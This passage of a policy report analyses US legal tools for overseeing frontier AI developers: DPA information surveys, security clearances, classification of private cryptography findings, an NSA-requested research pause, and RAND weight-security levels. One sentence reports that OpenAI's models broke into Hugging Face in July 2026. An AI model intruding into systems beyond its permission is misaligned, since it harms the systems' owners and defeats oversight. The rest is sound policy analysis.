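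Before requiring information, officials must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and confirm that no other agency already has adequate data. This gives cooperative developers a small advantage, because one that has already given its test results to CAISI can object if BIS asks for them again.

Officials can then seek information by regulation, subpoena or other means. They can require reports and record-keeping, inspect books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to enforce it, and disobeying the court's order is contempt. Willful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the prison term is likely to matter to its executives.

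The section also bars officials from publishing or disclosing a company's answers if the company asks for confidential treatment, unless the President decides that withholding them would harm the national defense. The maximum fine and prison term for an official who willfully breaks this rule are the same as those for refusing to answer.

This protection is weaker than it looks for an AI developer, because BIS also runs export controls and nothing in the section clearly stops it from using survey answers to decide whether to restrict a model. A developer that remembers the controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 will answer narrowly. BIS could get fuller answers by promising in writing to keep its survey staff separate from its licensing staff.

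### The one use on AI developers

Biden used section 705 in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Section 4.2 of the order required companies to report on "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that could be turned to seriously dangerous uses. Until the Commerce Department wrote a fuller definition, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters. According to LawAI, Commerce was requiring reports by late January 2024, but it did not publish the requirements.

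In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation to make the reporting routine. It would have covered companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or that had a cluster with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations per second and fast links between its machines. A cluster at the speed threshold would need 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the training threshold if it ran perfectly, but real training is several times slower. Each quarter, companies would have told BIS whether they had crossed either threshold or planned to within six months. BIS would then have sent them questions about training, security, ownership of the weights and safety tests, which they would have had 30 days to answer.

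Thresholds based on computing power are easy to check, and they cover a model before anyone knows what it can do. But they miss models that gain dangerous skills with little computing power, for instance by learning from a stronger model's outputs.

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under it and to undo whatever conflicted with his policy of promoting American AI leadership. Commerce had only proposed the regulation when the order was revoked, and did not finalize it.

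The revocation did not change section 705, so a President could order the same reporting again without asking Congress, provided the Act was in force. Trump's June 2026 order does not prevent this either, because its disclaimer concerns mandatory licensing, and a company that answers a questionnaire can still release its model whenever it likes.

### Whether the Act reaches future risks

No company challenged Biden's reporting duty in court before he left office, so its legality remains unsettled. Ashley Mehra made one of the fullest cases against it in a brief she wrote as a Yale law student. She argued that the President may collect only information that serves the Act's purpose of keeping the goods and services needed for defense available. Presidents have used the Act to get weapons, minerals, energy and vaccines. AI was not in short supply, and Biden's officials wanted information about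 models mainly to write rules later. The order's stated aims also included labeling AI-generated content and preventing discrimination. Mehra added that courts might apply the major questions doctrine because the reporting could be costly and Congress was still debating AI legislation.

LawAI's memorandum predates the brief but considers similar objections. It doubts the legal merit of the claims that the Act concerns production and not restriction, and that AI is not a national emergency. Section 705 explicitly mentions studies of industry, which BIS has conducted for years. But the memorandum also questions the order. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. His remark is not binding, but a court could cite it as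 evidence that ongoing peacetime reporting goes beyond past practice.

Mehra's case is weakest where she argues that the Act deals only with present needs. One provision she quotes is meant to keep critical components and technology available during "peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". An industrial survey is always partly about the future, since it is used to find out whether companies could meet a demand that has not yet come. Her complaint about the order's broad aims is much stronger. Officials could fix that problem by leaving out everything unrelated to defense.

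Mehra says a lawful order would need a clear connection to defense capabilities, a specific threat, and measures tied to a tangible defense need. She thinks courts would probably defer to Trump if he required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Officials might have struggled to name a specific threat in January 2025, but they could name one after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A survey limited to cyberattacks, weapons and theft of model weights would therefore probably survive a challenge, though a permanent duty to report on AI harms in general probably would not.

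### How Congress may change the power

The House Financial Services Committee approved H.R. 7688, the pending rewrite of the Act, 41–0 in April 2026. The bill had no Senate counterpart by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

Under Title I, the President could use priorities and allocations only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, and could control civilian distribution of a material for no more than a year, plus one extension of up to 180 days. Title III would become Title II, and decisions on loans and purchases would move from the President to agencies and members of an interagency committee. The Treasury Secretary would manage the fund, and the cap on its year-end balance would rise from $750 million to $2 billion. The government could not use the Act to buy shares if the purchase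 would give it 15 percent or more of a company. Title VII would become Title III, add public health to the definition of national defense, set up a subcommittee to study AI and other emerging technologies, and extend the Act to September 30, 2031.

*The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that presidents of both parties have turned the Act into a general tool for intervening in the economy. The narrower Title I would address part of this objection.

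The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would narrow the information power but raise the maximum fine for defying it tenfold, to $100,000. The bill deletes the words "or appropriate, in his discretion", so officials would have to show that the information was necessary. It also bars them from using the power to collect sensitive personal information. Companies could challenge actions under the Act only in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Developers might find that court a good place to sue, because its 1996 decision in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* is the source of Mehra's test of a clear connection between an order and its statute.

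### Bills that would make monitoring a duty

A new statute could improve on section 705 by listing exactly what developers must report, keeping the duty in force from year to year, and ending the argument over whether AI risk is a matter of production.

The most detailed proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. According to Spencer Fane, its four main parts would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish or file transparency reports, provide for outside verification of their compliance, protect whistleblowers, and bar states from enforcing their own frontier AI safety laws for three years. The revenue test exempts small companies, but it could also exempt a well-funded laboratory that builds powerful models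 and sells almost nothing. Section 705 lets officials question any company, so it does not have this gap.

Displacing state laws could also reduce monitoring if the federal reporting system started late or lacked staff. Congress could avoid this by displacing those laws only once federal reporting actually begins.

The Senate has been less receptive. On September 29, the day six companies signed the voluntary White House accord, opponents there blocked a safety-review bill that would have required monitoring by law.

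Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on October 16. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws because it was not precise enough.

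The court requirement protects developers from the kind of sudden restriction that Anthropic faced in June. But officials could not prove an imminent risk to a court without good evidence about the model, so weak reporting rules would make the blocking power nearly useless.

### What a survey could ask Developer X

Suppose the fictional Developer X rejects the cooperative research agreement and Congress extends the DPA. In March, a month after X's engineers start using the new model, BIS sends the same survey to X and its competitors. BIS would normally need approval from the White House budget office to survey ten or more companies, or most of an industry, so planning would have to start months earlier. CAISI's staff could write the technical questions.

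| Subject | What BIS could ask | What the survey would probably not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Chips owned and rented, suppliers, planned purchases, size of training runs | An order to delay or shrink a run |
| Dangerous skills | Results of cyber, chemical and biological tests that X has already run | New tests, or a version with reduced safeguards |
| Weights | Where X stores them, how many people can copy them, past attempts at theft | The weights themselves |
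| Staff | Number of foreign nationals by role and country | Sensitive personal files, if H.R. 7688 passes |
| Internal use | How much of X's code and research the model does | Models that X builds after it answers |

The entries on tests and weights are the least certain. Section 705 allows inspection of "property", and a government lawyer could argue that a model is property and that running it is an inspection. But inspecting something usually means looking at it as it is. Building a version without safeguards would require work, so officials who want X to do that would need a stronger power, such as a compelled contract. The weights are literally information, since they are numbers. But a demand for a copy would put the company's most valuable asset on a government computer, and a court would want clearer words from Congress before allowing that.

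The question on internal use would give the government some of the disclosure that Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed. The question suits an industrial survey because the answer affects how fast X can produce the next model. A single survey would soon be out of date, though. If X answered in April and finished a stronger prototype in June, BIS would not hear about it.

BIS could repeat the survey every six months, with a new statement of purpose each time. This would be closer to past practice than Biden's open-ended reporting duty and easier to defend. Officials could end it by not sending the next survey, and in a period of higher concern they could ask more often or subpoena particular records. Answering the survey would not by itself mean that X's 1,000 foreign nationals needed export licenses, because the report would go to the US government.

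A survey depends heavily on what X has written down. If X has never tested its model for biological skills, it can truthfully reply that it has no results, which gives it a reason not to run the test before the next survey. Officials can reduce this incentive by asking which tests X chose not to run and why. They still couldn't easily tell whether a truthful answer left out something important, and X's employees would be most likely to know.

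## Security clearances and classified findings

A survey gives the government information from developers, but some of the most useful information has to go from the government to developers. The NSA may know, for example, that a foreign spy service has broken into one of a company's suppliers. Officials cannot share that with a company that has no clearance, or show its engineers classified test questions. Clearances also raise the harder question of whether the government can make a company's own discoveries secret. That question became urgent in December 2026.

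### Getting a company cleared

The National Industrial Security Program sets the conditions under which private organizations receive classified information. Its rules are in 32 CFR part 117. Five agencies oversee the program for different kinds of classified information. Most companies deal with the Defense Department, whose Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) vets them and their staff and inspects their sites.

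A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor the company, and the company must need classified information to meet a legitimate government requirement. A developer therefore can't get cleared just in case it later wants a briefing. The sponsor doesn't have to be an agency, though, so a cleared cloud provider could sponsor a developer as its subcontractor. The need can arise under an agreement as well as a contract, so a CRADA that covers classified testing could probably support a sponsorship.

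The company must also be organized under US law, operate in the United States and have a record of honest business dealings. Three people need clearances: the senior manager, a facility security officer, and the official who runs the insider threat program. The two security officials must be US citizens and employees, and under the eCFR their clearances must match the company's level. Other executives can stay uncleared if DCSA agrees that the company can exclude them from classified matters. The senior manager has no such permanent exemption, so a chief executive who fails the background check can block the company's clearance.

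A developer can reduce these problems by putting classified work in a subsidiary, because DCSA assesses parent and subsidiary separately. But the engineers who understand the model usually work for the parent.

DCSA can set deadlines for the company's paperwork, but the section sets no deadline for the government's decision. There are two faster routes. DCSA may grant an interim clearance at its discretion. An agency may also request a limited clearance for one narrowly defined contract or agreement, if it explains its compelling need and formally accepts the risk. A limited clearance suits a first round of classified tests, since DCSA ends it when the need ends. It covers only the requesting agency's classified information, so a developer that wanted NSA briefings and Energy Department tests would need two limited clearances.

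### Foreign investors

DCSA also looks for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). Frontier developers are likely to have some, because they have raised money around the world. Gulf state funds, for example, have invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A foreign stake does not disqualify a company that accepts limits on what the investor can do. Corporate Compliance Insights ranks the usual instruments from least to most intrusive, and the U.S. Army's *FOCI Mitigation Instruments* explains when the first three apply:

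- **Board resolution.** The investor does not own enough voting stock to elect a director. The board undertakes to keep the investor away from classified information.
- **Security control agreement.** The investor is entitled to a board seat but does not control the company, which keeps full access to secrets at its clearance level.
- **Special security agreement.** A foreign owner controls the company, whose access to secrets is limited.
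- **Voting trust or proxy agreement.** US citizens whom the government has approved vote the foreign owner's shares, and the owner gives up most of its say.

A special security agreement limits a frontier developer's access to the secrets it would most want. A company under such an agreement can see nuclear weapons data, code-making material or compartmented intelligence only if the agency that controls the information agrees, as the Information Security Oversight Office explained in 2018.

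Influence can also come from a large foreign customer or lender that owns no shares. For these cases, the eCFR lists measures such as giving independent directors specific oversight duties and forming a security committee of senior executives.

The Pentagon wants to extend this review beyond classified work. According to Covington's *Proposed rule issued to implement expanded FOCI disclosure and risk mitigation requirements* (2026), a rule proposed on May 7 would require many contractors and subcontractors on unclassified projects to disclose their owners to DCSA and, where necessary, mitigate foreign influence. The statute behind the proposal exempts most commercial products, so a developer that sells the Pentagon only its standard model may be exempt. A developer that builds a special version would have a weaker claim to the exemption.

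If a foreign fund owned 8 percent of a hypothetical Developer X and had no board seat, a board resolution would probably be enough to address the foreign ownership. If the fund negotiated a seat in the next funding round, X would have to report the change and move to a security control agreement, and would be wise to settle the terms with DCSA before the round closed.

### People, rooms and networks

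Under the eCFR's definition of an authorized person, an employee of a cleared company may see classified information only after passing the government's vetting and signing a nondisclosure agreement, and only if they need that particular information for their work. Companies may request clearances only for employees who need them, so a developer cannot clear its whole research staff in case they are needed later.

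The government pays for the background investigations and charges nothing for the facility clearance. The company pays for its security staff, secure rooms and equipment. In early 2025, DCSA took about eight months on average to process a Top Secret case. The agency has been trying to cut its backlog since then, so a company should ask for the current figure before making plans.

Cleared employees also have to report personal matters such as foreign travel and close relationships with foreign nationals, under the Federal Register (2020) notice that put the program's manual into regulation. These duties are a greater burden at an AI company where a quarter of the staff are foreign than at a shipyard, because they affect ordinary friendships. Some good researchers will decline a clearance as a result.

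A company needs separate approval to keep classified material on its premises. Without that approval, its cleared employees can still work with the material at a government site. The government must also authorize any computer system that handles classified material, and this requirement is where AI differs most from other industries. Testers cannot enter a classified question into a model running in an ordinary data center. Either the developer installs the model on a classified network with enough AI chips to run it, or the testers use unclassified questions that only approximate the real ones. If testers train the model further on classified material, they would probably have to treat the resulting weights as classified, and the company could not move that copy back to its ordinary machines.

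### Clearing 60 people at Developer X

Suppose CAISI sponsors X for classified evaluations of its unreleased model, and X picks 60 of its 4,000 employees. The numbers are invented.

| Group | People | Reason for access |
|---|---|---|
| Key managers | 5 | The rule requires three; two more oversee the tests |
| Evaluation engineers | 28 | Run the model and interpret results |
| Safeguard engineers | 14 | Repair weaknesses that the tests find |
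| Security and network staff | 9 | Run the secure room and its computers |
| Lawyers and policy staff | 4 | Negotiate with agencies and decide what X may publish |

If X starts the paperwork in February and each case takes eight months, Top Secret clearances would arrive in October, a month after the planned release to trusted partners. X could request interim clearances, delay the release, or let government testers who are already cleared run the first tests and give X an unclassified summary. The last option is the quickest and needs almost no clearances at X, but the safeguard engineers could do little with a summary as vague as "the model helps too much with topic A."

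None of X's 1,000 foreign nationals can get an ordinary clearance, including permanent residents, whom the export rules treat much like citizens. According to a Defense Department checklist that STIG Viewer (2025) reproduces, a non-citizen may in rare cases get a "limited access authorization" if they have an unusual skill that a specific Defense Department project urgently needs and no suitable citizen is available. The authorization goes no higher than Secret, and nobody gets interim access. X might obtain one for a single outstanding biologist, but it could not staff a team that way.

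The 1,000 can still do nearly everything else, including training the model, building unclassified tests, designing safeguards and working from unclassified summaries, subject to any export license the underlying technology needs. The main difficulty is repairing safeguards. If the person who built X's biology filter is Canadian, a cleared colleague has to learn the filter well enough to fix it without being able to tell the builder why it needs fixing. X should therefore choose its 14 safeguard engineers for how well they know their foreign colleagues' systems, and negotiate in advance how much detail the unclassified summaries will contain.

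### What a clearance adds to each mode

For security hardening, clearances give X access to threat briefings, which are their cheapest use. Five cleared people can attend a briefing in a government office, so X needs no secure room of its own. For monitoring, clearances let company engineers attend classified tests of the kind CAISI's agreements already permit. For acceleration, clearances give X access to contracts to run models on classified networks, which require the most staff and equipment and bring in the most money.

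A clearance lets DCSA inspect how X handles classified information, but it gives the government no authority over X's unclassified research, so DCSA cannot tell X what to train or when to release it. Under the eCFR text, DCSA can invalidate a clearance, which stops the company from bidding on new classified work, or revoke it, which requires the company to return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. X can also ask to end the clearance. These sanctions matter more to companies with more classified business. With 60 cleared testers, X could give up its clearance in a month, whereas a developer earning a tenth of its revenue on classified networks would be reluctant to risk losing its clearance.

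The boundary between the two kinds of research has one important gap. The program protects secrets that contractors develop as well as those they receive, and for a classified contract the contracting agency alone writes the guidance on what is secret, according to the copy of the federal rules on CustomsMobile. Work outside such a contract can also become classified if it incorporates secrets the company learned under its clearance. An engineer who hears in a briefing that a certain attack works, and then develops it outside the contract, may have produced a secret.

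### When the government can classify a private discovery

President Obama's Executive Order 13526 (2009) governs most classification. An official with classification authority may classify information only if it falls under a listed subject, if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and if the government owns it, controls it, or had it produced. The listed subjects include cryptology and scientific matters related to national security. The last condition matters most for developers, because a mathematical result that a company's staff reach on the company's own computers does not meet it, however dangerous the result is.

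Telling the government about a result does not make the company's own copy classifiable. Officials can classify what they write about the result, including their assessment of which foreign systems it would break. To classify the result itself, they would need an interest in it, which they could get by buying it, paying for further work or directing the research. A developer that agrees to continue its research "for" an agency may make its results classifiable without realizing it.

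This test protects the company more than the researcher. An employee's work normally belongs to the employer, which can sign it over, so a foreign mathematician could lose access to her own proof because her employer made a deal.

Nuclear data is the exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing atomic weapons or producing their fuel is "Restricted Data" from the moment anyone creates it. The Energy Department applied this rule in 2001 to a private company's laser process for enriching uranium. If X's engineers prompt their model for warhead designs and it produces a good one, they may be holding Restricted Data on an ordinary server. This is a strong reason for X to leave tests of its model's nuclear weapons knowledge to people with the right clearances.

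The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also lets the patent office forbid an applicant to disclose an invention if an agency finds that publication would harm national security, even when the government has no stake in the invention. The order lasts a year, agencies can renew it, and the inventor can claim compensation. But the act covers only patent applicants, and a company that finds a weakness in someone else's cipher has little reason to seek a patent.

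The First Amendment limits all of these powers when officials try to stop publication. Mark and Scher (2025) explain in *Governing AI R&D* that a scheme for classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the speech threatens "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. Mark and Scher think commercial research might get less protection than academic work. They regard the Atomic Energy Act as a reasonable model for such a scheme, but conclude that agencies would need new legislation first.

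The case law is thin. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and the government dropped the case when similar material appeared elsewhere. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the licensing rules that kept him from publishing an encryption program. A district court ruled that the software was speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed as to its source code. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, the government loosened its rules, and the dispute ended without a binding precedent.

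### The NSA's request on cryptography

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how the company's Mythos Preview model helped to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and found a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use. Anthropic shared the findings with the government before publishing them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*.

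*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. On December 2 the NSA publicly urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The next day, The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to stop such research, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Any further work was to go to a small team that coordinates closely with the NSA.

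The Reuters account in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) added that Google had also paused and that Anthropic had been holding back since October. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. Reuters also learned of proposed rules that would require people in the AI industry to have clearances for sensitive cryptography work and let the NSA see significant code-breaking results first. It was unclear whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

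In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had reported them to the government. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. The statement mentions neither a pause nor classification.

Existing law gives the NSA little power to impose the pause. The findings came from the companies' own unreleased models, so they fail the ownership-or-control test for classification. The Atomic Energy Act doesn't cover codes, and nobody has reported a patent application. The government's own assessment would also weaken the case for a ban on publication. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes a statement in which the NSA and two other offices judged that the discoveries "do not present an immediate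 and widespread threat". Government lawyers could fairly reply that the harm would come from publishing the method, not from the existence of the weakness, but that argument would not justify stopping the research.

The proposed clearance requirement fits the existing program badly, because a company qualifies for clearance by needing access to government secrets, and private mathematics involves none. The NSA could solve this by putting the companies' small teams under contract, since the government could then classify their results as work done for it. One of Reuters' sources warned that some non-American cryptographers might be forbidden to see their own work. That would most likely happen through such contracts, and a limited access authorization would be little help, because code-breaking secrets are often classified above Secret, the highest level it covers.

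So the request depends on consent, and OpenAI's consent looks genuine. Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. Anthropic's position is harder to judge because it had already been through the June export controls, and any company with that experience would hesitate to refuse the NSA.

### Whether slowing down helps

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the field's foundations, published her objection, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), the day before the joint statement. She welcomes coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure of findings that threaten systems in use, but she opposes slowing the research. She argues that people come to trust cryptography when it survives attacks, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside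 one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in the field, though most cryptographers would agree with her about open scrutiny.

Recent events support her view that looking is valuable. The companies' findings prompted the NSA's warning, and Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. The joint statement cites her argument with approval. On the risk of falling behind, one of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If that gap holds for code-breaking, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead.

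The best argument for the pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work, and a method that nobody has developed cannot be stolen. Further findings also quickly lose value to defenders. Once everyone knows they must replace an old cipher, a second or third way to break it changes little for them but is still useful to a thief.

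That reasoning does not apply to the post-quantum replacements. Defenders need to know about a flaw in a new scheme before the whole internet has moved to it. Anthropic's attack on HAWK was this kind of research, as were the findings it published on November 30 about lattice methods, a leading basis for post-quantum encryption. A narrower request would have paused work on improving attacks against the old cryptography while encouraging tests of the new. The two may be hard to separate, since a technique developed for one problem often helps with another. But Reuters' sources describe a near standstill, and if they are right, the NSA has probably stopped some of the research defenders need most.

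### How hard secrecy is to leave

Private findings are usually not easy to classify, as the NSA's reliance on a request shows, although critics often say that classification is easy to enter and hard to leave. How hard it is to leave depends on the form the secrecy takes.

| Form | What starts it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification by executive order | A decision by an authorized official | A date chosen at the start, normally no more than 25 years away; or an earlier review |
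| Restricted Data | Creation of the data | Only a government decision to declassify |
| Patent secrecy order | A patent application and an agency's objection | Expiry after a year, unless the agency renews it |
| Personal nondisclosure agreement | An employee accepts access | Nothing, while the information stays secret |
| Informal pause | A request | Whatever the two sides agree |

Secrecy restrictions can outlast their formal end dates. Patent secrecy orders nominally last a year, but about 6,000 were in force in the early 2020s because agencies keep renewing them. Renewal is the safer choice for officials, who may be blamed for whatever follows if they let an order lapse.

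Publicity has ended secrecy restrictions more effectively than expiry dates have. In 1978 the NSA obtained secrecy orders on two private inventions, a cipher device by the computer scientist George Davida and a voice scrambler by a group of amateur inventors. The inventors went to the press, and the government lifted both orders within months. Academic cryptographers then agreed to a voluntary system for sending papers to the NSA for comment before publication. It never became law and faded as the field grew. The 1990s controls on exporting strong encryption also collapsed after years of lawsuits and industry pressure.

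These precedents suggest that secrecy over privately made cryptography can be reversed when outsiders know about it. The 2026 pause lasted for weeks without public knowledge and has no published text or end date. Formal classification would protect companies more in some ways. The executive order lets people with access challenge a classification, and it forbids classifying basic research that is not clearly related to national security. An informal pause has no procedure for challenging it or for exempting such research. VandeHei, who thinks the government has handled the episode well, also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models after NSA scrutiny, and compares the practice to "a secret regulatory regime".

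A developer can make it easier to end a research pause that the government has requested. If the NSA asked Developer X to stop a line of research, X could ask for a written request that names the subjects and expires after 60 days unless the NSA issues a new one. X should keep dated records of everything it found before any briefing, to show that those results were its own. Employees who receive classified briefings should stay off the paused research, so that nobody can later argue that they used what they heard. X should do this even though the project would lose some of its best people. It should also refuse government money for the paused work unless it is willing to have the results classified, and it should tell the mathematicians involved about that possibility before it signs a funding agreement.

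## Hardening a developer's security

Security clearances limit who may learn government secrets, but they do little to protect the ordinary company network where a developer keeps its weights and does most of its research. The government can help or push a developer to protect that network. The gentlest way is to share information about threats, and the firmest now available is to make good security a condition of a contract.

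### What each security level means

Most people who work on the subject use the five security levels defined in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND. RAND consulted about 30 experts from government, security firms and AI companies, sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and listed the minimum protection that would probably stop each class. Each level (SL1 to SL5) includes everything in the levels below it.

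| Level | Attackers it would probably stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, logs of sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Narrow software interfaces to the weights, approval by several people, an insider threat program, two independent layers of defense |
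| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

At SL3, staff work with the weights only through software that makes the file hard to copy. At SL4, the hardware also caps how fast data can leave. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and the cap is one megabyte a second, a thief inside the network would need about 23 days to copy them out, which gives defenders time to notice. But serving 5,000 users at once at 200 bytes a second each uses the whole megabyte, so a much lower cap would cut off customers. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such caps work and what they cost.

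The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought a cut that deep was unnecessary or unworkable. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but diverged more at each higher level. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The upper levels are educated guesses that RAND offers as benchmarks, not as a compliance standard, so Congress would be unwise to copy them into law word for word.

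### The fifth level and research secrets

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI developers, government specialists and data center operators, published a first draft of what the level would require. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion.

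The draft puts model development on a network with no outside connection. Inside it, the weights stay in enclaves, smaller zones that each occupy a single facility and run only code that staff have tested and signed. Large transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted disks. This might rule out training one model across several distant data centers, which the draft lists as an open problem. The buildings would follow the rules that intelligence agencies use for their most sensitive rooms, including shielding against radio leaks.

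Developers can't yet buy everything the draft calls for. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the host computer's processor for some of their protections, and their security model doesn't cover physical attacks. Chipmakers need years to add the missing protections, so the draft concentrates on work that developers must start early. The task force wants developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to. That suits a graduated relationship with government, because a developer could build the facilities in advance and accept the full restrictions only when the threat justified them.

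Research secrets need separate treatment. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's scale to the techniques that make models better. These techniques are well worth stealing because better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They are also easy to steal, since a ten-kilobyte note about a new method would get out in a hundredth of a second under the one-megabyte-per-second cap, and an engineer could memorize the idea.

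The main defense is to divide the work so that few people know a whole technique. At the top two levels, developers would also restrict researchers' travel, remote work and communications, and might need government help. A developer can choose different levels for its weights and its research secrets, such as SL4 for weights and level 2 for secrets. Most developers should probably start with a lower level for secrets, since protecting ideas interferes much more with daily work than protecting a file does.

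### Where developers stand

No developer publicly states its RAND level, as Thiergart noted in *Security*, a talk on data centers and weights, but company policies give some hints. When Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not state programs that target the company specifically. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends levels based on RAND's for particular dangerous capabilities, but does not certify that the company has reached them. The auditors that six companies promised under the September accord may learn more, but they will report to company boards.

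*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that private investment could get AI developers to SL3 in about one year and to SL4 in two to three. It estimates that SL5 would take at least five years and need active support from national security agencies. That puts SL5 in 2031 or later, well after the task force's target. The two dates may be compatible, because the target is for an option to reach SL5 rather than a working SL5 system, but the later date looks more realistic given how much depends on chips that nobody sells yet. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from its recommendations.

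### Why companies may need the state

Gekker and colleagues give two main reasons. First, only the government can run secure sites with classified protections or use counterintelligence officers against a foreign spy service. Second, each extra layer of protection costs a company more, while much of the benefit goes to the public. If a foreign state used stolen weights to attack hospitals, the developer would bear only a small part of the damage.

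Their examples of the threat are less persuasive on this point. North Korean workers have used stolen identities to get remote jobs at American companies, and a former Google engineer was convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Better identity checks and SL3 controls would have made both schemes much harder, and a company can pay for those itself.

The case for state help is stronger for vetting. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private background checks can ever be good enough for SL5. Federal law bars most private employers from giving staff polygraph tests, and a company that kept people away from the weights because of their national origin would risk a discrimination suit. Federal agencies can investigate an employee's finances and foreign contacts in ways that a private employer cannot.

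### Sharing threat information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces the legal risk for companies that warn each other and the government about attacks. A company that shares a "cyber threat indicator", such as the address of a hacker's server or a method of getting past a security control, is immune from lawsuits over the sharing if it follows the act's rules. It must first remove personal information that it knows has no direct connection to the threat. Companies that exchange indicators with each other for security reasons do not break antitrust law. The government cannot release what they share under the Freedom of Information Act or use it to regulate their lawful activities.

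The act's immunity for sharing with the government generally depends on using the Department of Homeland Security's channel, and the President cannot designate the NSA as an alternative. A developer that finds an intruder should therefore report through Homeland Security first and then discuss the report with the NSA, since the act protects follow-up conversations.

The definition of an indicator also fits some AI threats badly. It covers methods of tricking an employee into letting an attacker in, but it doesn't clearly cover the name of an engineer whom a foreign service has bribed. Information about a model's dangerous capabilities doesn't fit either, unless it describes an attack or a weakness.

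Each company pays for its own sharing. Nobody inspects the companies, and one that shares nothing faces no penalty under the act. The act also directs agencies to share threat information with companies, including classified information with people who hold clearances.

The act expires on December 11, the same day as the DPA. Congress has let it lapse twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), and had not extended it further by late November. The next stopgap would probably extend both.

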